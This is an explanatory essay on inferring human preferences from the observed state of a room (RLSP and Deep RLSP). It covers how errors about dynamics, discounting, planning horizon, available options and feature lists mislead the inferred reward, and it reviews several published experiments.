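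The smaller the modelling error, the larger the rewards must be for it to cause a large error about preferences. If every outcome's reward were between −10 and 10, the same error could change the action's average reward by at most 0.02. The theorem may therefore depend on rewards more extreme than anyone actually has.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply to this kind of objection. Ruling out strange true rewards does not help by itself, because for every true reward there are others that would produce the same behaviour but are far from it. Having the learner favour some candidates over others does not help in general either, because whichever candidate it picks, some true reward far from it would have produced the same behaviour. But they agree that the result may no longer hold if the true reward and the inferred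 reward must both come from a restricted set. A limit on the size of rewards is one such restriction. It would protect a person whose preferences are reasonably strong compared with the limit, as most people's preferences about their homes seem to be.

### Impatience and noise

A wrong discount rate causes the same problem as wrong dynamics. Suppose Alice can go to the garden directly or through the kitchen, and her reward is changed by adding 450 for entering the kitchen and subtracting 500 for going from there to the garden. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the 500 counts as 450 and the two changes cancel. If the multiplier is 0.91, the 500 counts as 455 and the kitchen route becomes worse by 5. A robot that assumes 0.9 cannot tell whether Alice's reward includes these changes, though at 0.91 they could reverse her choice of route.

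Theorem 4 generalises this. In any world where actions affect what happens, if the robot has the discount rate wrong by any amount, its model again cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

A wrong estimate of the noise in Alice's choices is harmless by comparison. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it infers a reward twice as large as the true one, which ranks every policy the same way. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that the model is robust to any error in β. That earlier paper classified an inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so it could not distinguish small errors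 from large ones.

Small errors about the policy can also be serious by this measure. If two options differ in value by 0.02, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better one 50.5% of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would pick it 49.5% of the time, so an observer whose estimate of this rate is off by one percentage point could get her preference backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can rule this out. This seems less worrying than the results about dynamics, because a person who is almost indifferent loses little when a robot gets her preference backwards. The measure ignores how much is at stake because it scales every reward to the same length.

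### How much of this applies to RLSP

The theorems concern an observer who knows Alice's complete policy, whereas RLSP sees only one state. The weights affect that state, s0, only through her policy, so RLSP cannot distinguish any rewards that the better-informed observer cannot tell apart.

The observer in the theorems already knows what Alice did, but RLSP also needs the dynamics to work that out. The mistake about the dusty vase came from this step, so RLSP could go badly wrong even if the theorems did not apply to it.

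The proof of Theorem 5 does not carry over directly to RLSP, because it needs rewards that depend on how a person gets from one state to the next, and RLSP only scores states. A score for each square of the board could not express either reward in the table, since every square would have to be worth 1 to somebody arriving from the left and −1 to somebody arriving from the right. The kitchen example also fails, because the garden has the same score whichever way Alice reaches it.

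In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate confirm that S′-redistribution disappears if rewards cannot depend on the next state, and that Theorem 5 may then not apply. They warn that a model can still lack robustness. When the robot has to recover the exact ranking of policies, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to errors in β. A mistake about the dynamics would be harmless only if, for every reward in the restricted set, it had exactly the same effect on behaviour as some change in β.

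Different preferences can also produce the same behaviour when they depend only on features of the state. Suppose Alice sows seeds from a mixed packet, and each seed produces a red flower 30% of the time and a white one otherwise. She values a red flower at 8 and a white one at −2, so sowing a seed is worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1. Weights of 1 for each colour would also make it worth 1, as would 708 for red and −302 for white. If she can choose whether to sow but not which colour comes up, we cannot tell from her behaviour which of these pairs is hers. If the true proportion of red flowers is 30.1%, however, sowing is worth 1.01 with her actual weights, 1 with the equal weights and 2.01 with the extreme ones.

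RLSP's prior keeps it away from the extreme pair. If the robot infers that sowing is worth 1, a Gaussian prior centred on zero gives weights of about 0.5 for red and 1.2 for white. With those weights, the mistake about the proportion changes the value of sowing by less than 0.1%, so a slightly wrong model does RLSP very little harm here. But the robot also infers that Alice prefers white flowers, and it would plant the white seeds if it could sort them by colour. It would make this mistake even with perfect dynamics, for the same reason that it could not separate the energy from the gas.

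The result about noise carries over. If Alice makes fewer mistakes than RLSP assumes, the likelihood peaks at weights that are too large by a common factor, which leaves their ranking of policies unchanged. But Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to a multiple of the reward Alice specified, so doubling the inferred weights doubles their influence relative to the specified reward. The robot might then refuse a small risk to the vase that Alice would have accepted.

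### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a worst case of their own. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they can take any data set and any model of behaviour and construct a person who almost matches the model but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. This person favours exactly the actions in the data, and not the actions right beside them. In their example, the person overweights a tiny range of actions by a factor of a billion, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues reasonably think such people are unlikely to exist.

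Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward weights vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy) ]

Here θ* is the true set of weights and θ̃ is the inferred set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the assumed policy predicts the person's choices, and the average on the right is over the states she visits. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

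Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch. But the condition can fail in ordinary situations. In their three-by-three gridworld, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

In the earlier examples, the formula sets no limit on the error. The quasar's weight has no effect on the probability of any action, so the logarithm is flat in that direction and c is zero. The same is true of the weights on energy and gas when one rises as the other falls. Hong and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by assuming that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate this assumption, that Hong and colleagues' paper leaves log-concavity mostly unexamined, and that it measures error by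 the difference between weights.

Hong and colleagues tested whether errors about preferences stay in proportion to errors in the model when the mistakes are more natural. In three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person steered a figure either to a distant goal worth 3 or to a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. The figure moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The person underestimated this risk, so she headed for the goal too boldly. The robot assumed that she knew the true risk and inferred how much the goal was worth to her. Its error grew with the divergence between her policy and the assumed one, but less than proportionally. The same happened when she was instead too short-sighted.

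They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the robot had to infer the pad's location. Ten people played it, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred location fell as the researchers changed the robot's model of the player from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation policy, and no small modelling error produced a terrible reward. This is encouraging, but in each of these experiments the robot had only one number to infer, so no error could raise one weight while lowering another.

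Even in small simulations, an ordinary mistake about how a person chooses can badly distort what a robot infers about their preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one gridworld, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a poor reward nearby because a better one was beyond that range. The robot that assumed Boltzmann-rationality concluded that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the better one.

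Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study wrong dynamics directly. Their learner copies an expert who acted under different dynamics. As in RLSP, rewards depend only on the state and the learner sees no actions, but it does know how often the expert was in each state. They prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

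γ · |R|max · d / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount, |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and d is the largest total difference between the two sets of dynamics in the probabilities that follow any one action.

In one example, one action leads to a good state worth 1 at every later step, and another leads to a bad state worth −1. The good action always works for the learner, but for the expert it fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner can only match how often the expert ends up in the bad state by choosing that state a tenth of the time, so it treats the expert's bad luck as a preference. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it scores 7.2 instead of 9. If the good action had failed 1% of the time, the learner would have scored 8.82, so the loss is proportional to the mismatch.

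Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy, a robust learner that is trained as if an opponent sometimes took control and made the worst possible move. In this example, if the opponent takes control 10% of the time, its moves can account for the expert's bad outcomes, and the loss disappears. They tested the method in four gridworlds and a world of coloured objects, varying the rate of random movement from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The ordinary learner got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one performed more like a learner that knew the true reward. The robust learner sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise. A designer also has to choose how often the opponent takes control, which requires a rough idea of how wrong the dynamics are. The tests measured how well the learner performed, not how accurately it inferred the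 reward.

Both papers' guarantees weaken quickly when the distant future matters. Hong and colleagues prove that if the robot is wrong about the dynamics the person plans with, the divergence is at most 2|A| · |R|max/(1 − γ)² times the mismatch, where |A| is the number of actions. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, that factor is 75,000. A mistake of one percentage point about the risk of moving the wrong way would allow a divergence of 1,500, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. The actual errors were much smaller, but the experiments do not cover pasts as long as those RLSP might have to reconstruct in a real house.

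When the past is long, the size of the error per step can be a poor guide to how far it will mislead the robot. For example, suppose Alice's curtains fade with probability 0.001 per step and she has spent 5,000 steps in the house. A robot that puts the rate at 0.0005 still expects faded curtains 92% of the time, so it has little reason to suspect that she bleached them. A robot that puts the rate at zero would suspect her, even though its error per step is also tiny and only twice as large.

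## Moving boxes, a messy room and a wrong model of the person

A robot that knew exactly how fast curtains fade would not infer that Alice had bleached them. It could still misjudge her preferences, because RLSP also depends on a model of how she decides what to do. That model can be wrong about how far ahead she plans, how much time she has and which options are open to her.

### The day before the move

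Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house. Her living room is full of packed boxes, and the robot infers that she wants boxes in her living room. She packed them for the move, which happens after the robot arrives. RLSP assumes that Alice was maximising her reward over an episode that ends when the robot arrives, so in its model nothing that happens after s0 is worth anything to her.

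Suppose the effort of packing a box has a reward of -1 for Alice, and having it packed will be worth 5 to her when the van comes tomorrow. Packing a box then has a net reward of 4, and a Boltzmann-rational Alice who can either pack a box or leave it packs it 98% of the time. She packs all of 20 boxes with a probability of about 70%. RLSP leaves out the 5, so under her true weights packing a box has a reward of -1. She would then pack each one 27% of the time, and all 20 about once in 250 billion attempts. If the robot instead supposes that having a box in the living room is worth 5 to her in itself, the probability that she packs all 20 returns to about 70%.

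The next morning, every box the movers carry out lowers the robot's score. If the robot comes to the new flat, it has a reason to leave the boxes packed.

The same assumption distorts how the robot models Alice around the vase. If a broken vase reduces her reward by 0.5 at every step, breaking it with ten steps left before s0 would reduce her total reward by 5, and in the model she takes the safe route 99% of the time. With one step left, the reduction would be 0.5, and she takes the safe route only 62% of the time. RLSP therefore models Alice as becoming careless just before the robot arrives, although the real Alice expects to go on living with the vase.

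Shah admits that there was no good reason for the assumption. The researchers took it from the version of IRL they adapted, where it does less harm because a person demonstrating a task usually finishes it, and the recording ends there. They had nearly finished the project when they noticed the mistake, and they left it in because the method worked well enough and redoing everything would have taken a lot of work. In Shah's later dissertation, the robot still observes "the final state produced" by a person's actions.

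### Giving Alice a future

In an infinite-horizon model, Alice always expects more steps to come. Gleave and Toyer explain that the value of a state then no longer depends on the time step, so she behaves the same way whenever she is in the same state. The value of a state becomes

V(s) = ln Σa exp( θ · f(s) + γ Σs′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

where γ is the discount. V appears on both sides, and repeated substitution leads to a single answer as long as γ is less than 1. A packed box now gets its value from the states it leads to, including tomorrow's.

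This makes the true explanation available, but the robot could still explain the boxes by supposing that Alice likes them. Suppose each box spends 2 steps in the living room and its contents then spend 100 steps in the new flat, after discounting. Any two weights that give the same total for 2 × (box) + 100 × (contents in the new flat) explain the packing equally well. The same kind of tie arose between energy and carbon dioxide, but here the prior helps by making the weight on the contents 50 times as large as the weight on the box, because a small weight that counts for 100 steps can add as much to the total as a large one that counts for 2. This requires the robot to know that a move is coming and to have a feature for belongings in the new flat.

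RLSP can mistake a means for an end even when it has access to the whole plan. In the apple room, it gave a small positive weight to carrying an apple, which was only a step towards putting it in the basket. Steinhardt and Evans explain why such mistakes can be hard to get rid of, using the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it represents the link between the task and the goal might bring it below 99%, making the false model more accurate.

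People interpret unfinished plans fairly well. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people guess what someone is doing from a single snapshot. The snapshot could come from anywhere along the person's path, so the method simulates both a past that leads to it and a future that continues to a possible goal. It weights each complete path through the snapshot by one over the path's length, because someone on a longer path spends a smaller share of their time in any one place.

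In one gridworld, locked doors separate a figure from three gems. When people see the figure next to a green key, they infer that it wants the key in order to reach the blue gem. The algorithm infers the same from ten sampled paths per goal, whereas an earlier method needed over 300,000 samples per goal in a simpler gridworld. The key plays the same role as Alice's boxes. But the algorithm assumes that the figure has a single goal, while RLSP has to infer how much Alice cares about many things at once, including things she is only trying not to break.

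Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, deal with a related problem in a different kind of reward learning, where people compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual model scores a clip by adding up the rewards within it, which leaves out the future just as RLSP does. Marklund and Van Roy point to earlier experiments in which rewards learned this way ended up expressing rewards that people merely anticipated. Their own model scores a clip as

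Σt r(st, at) + V(sT)

where V(sT) is the person's own estimate of how well things will go from the last state of the clip. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The model can attribute this to V, because losing the queen makes defeat more likely, and keep r for winning the game. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms about how a person's preferences fit together, r comes out right even if the person's beliefs about the future are wrong.

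Their proof relies on knowing which of any two clips the person prefers, but here the robot has only s0. If it could choose V freely, it could explain the whole room by assuming that Alice expected good things to follow from it. It would then learn nothing about her rewards, though this is better than wrongly inferring that she values boxes. The infinite-horizon version of RLSP avoids this problem by calculating V from the weights and the dynamics, but it has to assume that Alice's expectations are correct.

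### Bob's messy room

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot would find it hard to work out from the mess how clean he would ideally want the room to be.

How badly the robot misjudges Bob depends on whether it knows he is busy. Suppose he has one free hour every evening, and tidying is worth 2 to him but catching up on work is worth 6. He then tidies on about 2% of evenings. If the robot knows about his work, a week without tidying should barely change its view of him, because he would probably have left the room messy even if he valued tidiness at 2. The odds that he doesn't care about tidiness, rather than valuing it at 2, rise by a factor of only 1.1.

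If the robot instead models Bob as choosing only between tidying and doing nothing, the same week multiplies those odds by about 23,000, because the model predicts that a man who valued tidying at 2 would tidy on 88% of evenings. This robot becomes confident of something false, whereas the well-informed robot learns almost nothing. Their models differ only in what else Bob could have done with the hour.

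Mistakes like this matter a great deal for a household robot, because the state of the house is likely to be misleading about the jobs the robot is there to do. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways in which people want their house to be different from how it currently is, and someone who buys a cleaning robot probably has more mess than they have time to clean. Shah and Krasheninnikov also note that the reward inferred from a messy room won't encourage cleaning, even if the specified reward does. RLSP adds the two rewards together, so if the robot has inferred that Bob likes the mess, it may not clean up when he asks.

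Bob might also have had the time and kept putting the job off. Steinhardt and Evans simulate this with a version of Alice who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. After she has relaxed for six days, an IRL model that treats her as rational apart from random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model infers that her choices were mostly noise, and its estimate of how much she cares ends up not much higher than at the start. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

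A robot that uses RLSP and arrives on the sixth day sees only the unwritten paper. It cannot tell whether Alice is busy, indifferent or procrastinating. Assuming that Alice is Boltzmann-rational doesn't help much, because that allows for mistakes in all directions, while procrastination is always a mistake in the same direction. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), reward learning still typically assumes that people are optimal or noisily optimal, although some methods do model systematic mistakes.

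### Guessing how long Alice has been acting

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the designer sets the wrong value for T, the length of Alice's past. They ran RLSP with different values of T and measured the true reward the robot earned as a fraction of the maximum expected true reward.

The robot did worse when T was too small. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so the robot is still unsure what she wants.

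When T was too large, the robot still learned what to avoid, but it got worse at inferring tasks. It infers a task from how often something happened, and each extra step lowers that rate. Suppose Alice has a chance to pick an apple every five steps. If she has been acting for ten steps, two apples in the basket mean that she took every chance she had. If she has been acting for 100 steps, she took only two chances out of 20 and can't be very keen on apples. The robot infers a prohibition from something that never happened, so extra steps only add occasions on which it didn't happen.

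At worst, the robot did about as well as it did with the specified reward alone. This is what one would expect if the evidence fades and the prior pulls the inferred weights back towards zero.

Rohin Shah's later prediction is much less reassuring. He expects RLSP to prove fragile when there are slight errors in the features, the set of available actions or the dynamics. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it varied only T and left those three things correct. It also could not reveal the moving-boxes error, where the robot may know exactly how long Alice has been acting but wrongly thinks that she stops caring at s0. Shah's prediction is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the examples of the boxes and Bob's room support it. In both, the evidence for a false preference is strong, and there is no reason to expect the inferred weights to fall back to zero.

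In the real world, people make long plans with many stages. Shah and colleagues think RLSP might infer bad rewards if T is too small to cover the whole plan, especially with an uninformative prior. They don't know how serious this would be.

In ordinary IRL, it can help to assume that the expert looks less far ahead than they really do. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a robot with few demonstrations often copies the expert better under this assumption. A longer horizon allows more complicated behaviour, so the robot can more easily overfit the few examples it has. A shorter horizon makes the robot itself short-sighted, so the best choice lies in between. Xu and colleagues propose learning the horizon together with the reward, by choosing the horizon that best predicts demonstrations the robot has not yet used.

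This result does not apply directly to RLSP, because T sets both how far ahead Alice looks and how much of her past the robot takes into account. Shortening T therefore discards evidence, whereas Xu and colleagues keep the same demonstrations whatever horizon they assume. An infinite-horizon version of RLSP would separate the two roles, with γ describing Alice's foresight and T the length of her past. But with a single observed state, the robot would have no other data for checking its choice of γ or T.

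Deep RLSP makes T less critical in a different way. Lindner and colleagues train its backward simulation on many kinds of pasts, so it no longer assumes that Alice was in a particular place exactly T steps ago. However, it also can't use information about where she started. In principle it might infer that she began in s0 and did nothing, though they did not find this to be a problem in their experiments. Deep RLSP still treats s0 as the end of the episode, so the boxes would cause the same difficulty as before.

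### Peanuts and other options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shop that sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and in a cheaper, dull packet that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

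The robot has the wrong choice set. It models the shop correctly, including the cheap packet on the shelf, but it wrongly assumes that the shopper considered that packet. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example in which someone walks to a café that has already closed. A robot that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk.

Freedman and colleagues take the idea of choice sets from Jeon and colleagues. Researchers still use it, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). When the evidence is the state of the world, the choice set consists of every state that the person could have reached in T steps. The probability of a choice c is

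P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σc′ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

where r(c) is the expected reward of an option under θ. The person's actual choice appears in the numerator, and the robot can see it. Everything the person turned down appears only in the denominator, and the robot has to guess it.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In four 20-by-20 gridworlds containing lava, a simulated person showed the robot the best path in their choice set, and the robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and wasted time. For each class of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets per gridworld, each made up of the person's real set and the set the robot assumed. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Regret is negative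 when a mistake helps.

| Robot's assumed options | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's usual error | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some real ones missing | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Some false ones added | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Some false ones added | No | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

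"Best option" means the best in either set, so a "no" means that only the robot believed it was available. The median regret was zero in all five classes because the wrong belief often didn't change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

If the robot is wrong about which options a person had, it can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person can choose only between two long paths through a lot of lava, and picks the one with slightly less. The robot doesn't know about the worse path, and wrongly believes that several shorter paths with less lava were available. To the robot, the person seems to have picked the longest path with the most lava, so it concludes that they like lava and long paths.

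Swapping the robot's and the person's choice sets turns one of the first two rows into the other. A missing option becomes an added one, and the regret changes sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version and the person would make the same choice from either set. A designer who was equally likely to list too many options or too few would then lose nothing on average, though the robot might still do badly in a particular house.

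Random choice sets are not very realistic, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge. In a fifth gridworld, they gave the simulated person a plausible bias. People tend to hear "goal" as the place where a journey ends, so the person considered only paths that finished at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person had to demonstrate a long path with some lava, and the robot took this as a rejection of the lava-free one. This single option, which the person had never considered, led to a regret of 0.666 and an entropy change of −0.614. Entropy change compares how spread out the robot's beliefs should have been with how spread out they were, and the negative value means that the robot was less certain than it should have been.

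### A vase that Alice cannot reach

All these experiments used demonstrated paths, and Freedman and colleagues left other kinds of evidence for future work. But the formula can also be applied to the state of a room. Suppose a previous tenant left an ugly vase on a high shelf that Alice cannot reach. The robot wrongly thinks she could have taken it down, and considers it equally likely that she would value its removal at 3, that she is indifferent, or that she would value keeping it at 3. With β = 1, the robot expects the vase to still be there with a probability of 5%, 50% or 95% respectively. Seeing the vase there makes the robot 64% confident that she likes it and only 3% confident that she wants it gone. If the robot believes she has had ten separate chances to remove the vase, its confidence that she likes it rises above 99%.

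Alice actually had only one option, so the robot should have stayed at 33% for each possibility, as it should have with the dusty vase she could not reach.

If Alice dislikes the vase, this case belongs in the fourth row of the table, since her best option exists only in the robot's model. The average regret in that row was moderate because a person with several options can usually avoid at least one that is even worse. But Alice had no choice, so if she hates the vase, the only state she could have left behind is the one she likes least among those the robot thinks were possible, and the robot learns the opposite of the truth. The shopper who saw only one packet of peanuts was in the same position.

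Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers err towards giving the robot a large choice set, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. For the vase on the shelf, this is the wrong way to err. A robot that didn't know about Alice's stepladder would leave out an option she had, and would learn nothing from the vase. If she had used the stepladder to take the vase down, the robot would find the room in a state its model ruled out, and could tell that the model was wrong. Freedman and colleagues leave such cases out of their comparison because the robot can detect them and fall back on safe behaviour. The right size for the choice set therefore depends partly on how much is lost by falling back, which is very little for a robot that can simply leave a vase alone.

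Knowing more about the house would not always help. Suppose Alice has forgotten about a stepladder at the back of a cupboard. A robot with a perfect model of the house would work out that she could have used it to remove the vase, and would then conclude that she likes the vase. A less capable robot that had never looked in the cupboard would not draw that conclusion.

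## Poor features and the simulated cheetah

Even if a robot knows how dust settles, how far ahead Alice plans and which shelves she can reach, it still needs a featurisation, in effect a list of the things she might care about. RLSP cannot get this list from the room. In every gridworld so far, a designer supplied it.

### A reward that fits too well

If the designer supplies no features and lets the reward be any function of the state, Shah expects the robot to learn a degenerate reward, such as 1 for s0 and 0 for every other state. This reward would imply that Alice spent all her time producing exactly the room the robot found, including the angle of the cushions.

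By RLSP's standard, this degenerate reward is an excellent explanation. It accounts for the intact vase, the open book on the sofa and Alice standing at the window, whereas a dislike of broken vases accounts only for the vase. If the world has no chance events, Alice can reach s0 in time, and the reward gives s0 a high enough score, she will almost certainly be there at the last step, so p(s0 | θ) is close to 1. A reward built from a few sensible features almost never gives s0 so high a probability.

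But the robot could do very little with it. If the date is part of the state, the robot can never return to s0 after midnight, and every state it can reach from then on scores 0. It would have no preference between straightening a cushion and smashing the vase. RLSP's Gaussian prior wouldn't help, because it pulls each state's score towards zero without connecting it to the score of any other state.

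Features make that connection. If a room holds ten objects, each either whole or broken, it has 1,024 possible states. An unrestricted reward needs a separate number for each state, while a weighted sum of ten features needs only ten numbers. The weight for the vase applies in all 512 states where the vase is broken, including those that nobody has ever seen. However, the robot can't consider any preference that the ten features don't express.

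Ordinary IRL also has to avoid degenerate rewards. As Shah notes, RLSP can hardly escape a problem that IRL faces with strictly more data.

### A vase, a carpet and the wrong list

A small example shows how the choice of feature list changes what the robot infers from the same evidence. Alice crosses a room ten times, and the robot then finds the vase intact. At each crossing she could have walked straight through the vase or gone round it on a carpet. Breaking the vase would lower her reward by 5, and she doesn't care about carpets. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each crossing as a separate choice and count each feature once per crossing. The robot's prior for each feature's weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

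The robot then has to cross a second room, which has a vase in the middle of a carpet and bare floor around the edge. The last column gives the robot's score for walking through the vase, compared with 0 for the bare floor. Alice's score would be −5.

| Features on the list | Alice's safe routes | Weight on broken vases | Weight on carpets | Score for walking through the second vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
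| Vases only | One, carpeted | −2.6 | none | −2.6 |
| Carpets only | One, carpeted | none | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Both | One, carpeted | −1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Both | Four, one of them carpeted | −1.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

In the second row, the robot's reward function cannot include vases. The robot can see that the vase is intact and can work out that Alice kept going round it, but it can only explain this by inferring that she likes carpets. It therefore walks through the second vase to stay on a carpet, a route it would have had no reason to prefer if it had learned nothing.

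In the third row, both features are on the list, but Alice could never avoid the vase without stepping on the carpet. The evidence determines only the difference between the two weights, just as it determined only the sum for energy and carbon dioxide, and the prior divides that difference equally between them. The robot is therefore indifferent to breaking the second vase, and would remain so after a thousand crossings, which would only make both weights larger.

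The fourth row adds three bare routes round the vase. The carpet then explains much less, and its weight falls to 0.6. Shah and colleagues found a small positive weight on carpets for a similar reason: most of Alice's possible paths crossed one. Irrelevant features cause errors when they happen to vary with relevant ones. A feature for the colour of the ceiling, which Alice never changed, would do no harm because its weight would stay at zero.

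*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests several faults of this kind in a continuous environment, where one learner infers another's reward, and warns that the result is "only as good as the chosen basis". Redundant features did little harm. The learner's average return was −131.8 with two of them and −130.9 with five, both better than the baseline. The tests also cover an easily overlooked fault, in which the true reward contains products of two measurements but the model has only a term for each measurement alone. For example, separate features for candles and papers can't express Alice's preferences if she doesn't mind a lit candle or loose papers on the table but minds very much about a lit candle among loose papers.

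### How Deep RLSP simulates the past

In Deep RLSP, Lindner and colleagues replaced the designer's list of features with ones that a neural network learns. They also replaced the exact sum over all possible pasts with a sample of likely ones, since a robot with continuously moving joints has too many possible pasts to list.

The method starts from a collection of states and actions that requires no human input. In the experiments, it came from a simulated robot moving at random. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the state from them, learns the features from this collection. This training is called self-supervised because the original state serves as the target, so nobody has to label anything. The reward is a weighted sum of the compressed numbers, θ · φ(s).

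Deep RLSP then improves its guess about θ by repeating these steps:

1. It simulates backwards from s0. One network, the inverse policy, guesses which action led to the present state. Another, the inverse dynamics model, guesses which state that action started from. Alternating between them produces a past of any length.
2. It simulates forwards with a policy that it has trained to do well under the current θ.
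3. It adds up the features along both sets of simulations and moves θ in the direction of the difference.

∇θ ln p(s0 | θ) ≈ E_backward[ Σt φ(st) ] − E_forward[ Σt φ(st) ]

This has the same form as RLSP's gradient in a world without chance events. But after each change to θ, the policy has to adapt to the new weights, and the inverse policy has to learn from the new policy's behaviour.

Poor features affect both averages. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the state, which may not be what people care about. If a crack in a vase covers 20 pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture, a network that ignores it still gets 99.8% of the picture right. The vase's condition may then be missing from φ, in which case the difference between the two averages cannot reflect it. Also, if the robot never lit a candle during its random movements, the autoencoder had no lit candles to learn from.

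A faulty backward model affects only the first average, but it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the vase is broken for an average of five steps out of ten in the forward simulations. A correct backward model starts from a whole vase and never produces a broken one, because broken vases do not mend. The difference is −5, so the weight on broken vases falls. Now suppose the backward model has not learned that breakage is permanent, and the pasts it simulates contain a broken vase for an average of six steps out of ten. The difference becomes +1, and the robot begins to reward breakage. As with the dusty vase, an error in the robot's model of how the world changes leads it to a wrong conclusion about Alice's preferences.

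### Running backwards and standing upright

Lindner and colleagues tested the method in 2021. In the gridworlds they still needed the hand-written features, so those tests checked only the backward and forward simulations. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers train jointed figures to walk and run, the features had to come from the network. One of these figures, the cheetah, is flat and runs on two legs.

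For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward, took a state from its behaviour, and gave only that state to Deep RLSP. The aim was to avoid collecting human feedback, such as the 750 comparisons of video clips that an earlier method needed to teach the cheetah to run forward. Learning from a single state is easier than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state records the speed of each joint as well as its position, and so contains some information about movement.

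The table compares Deep RLSP with AverageFeatures, a cruder method that rewards whatever features s0 has. AverageFeatures had earlier let the toy train run down.

| Task, from one observed state | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pendulum upright | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run backwards as a cheetah | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

On the cheetah, AverageFeatures, which ignores dynamics, reached 93% of the score of the policy trained on the true reward, while Deep RLSP reached 43%. On the pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, AverageFeatures let the pole fall almost immediately.

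AverageFeatures probably does well here because the features are raw measurements, including speed. Suppose the cheetah's speed in s0 is −10, meaning it is running backwards. AverageFeatures uses the features of s0 as its weights, so it multiplies any later speed by −10. Running at −10 then scores 100, and running at −12 scores 120. The true reward is also higher for running faster, so optimising either reward leads to nearly the same behaviour. AverageFeatures needs no knowledge of the past, because s0 itself contains evidence of what the cheetah was doing. It also has no backward model that could be wrong, which may be why it did better than Deep RLSP.

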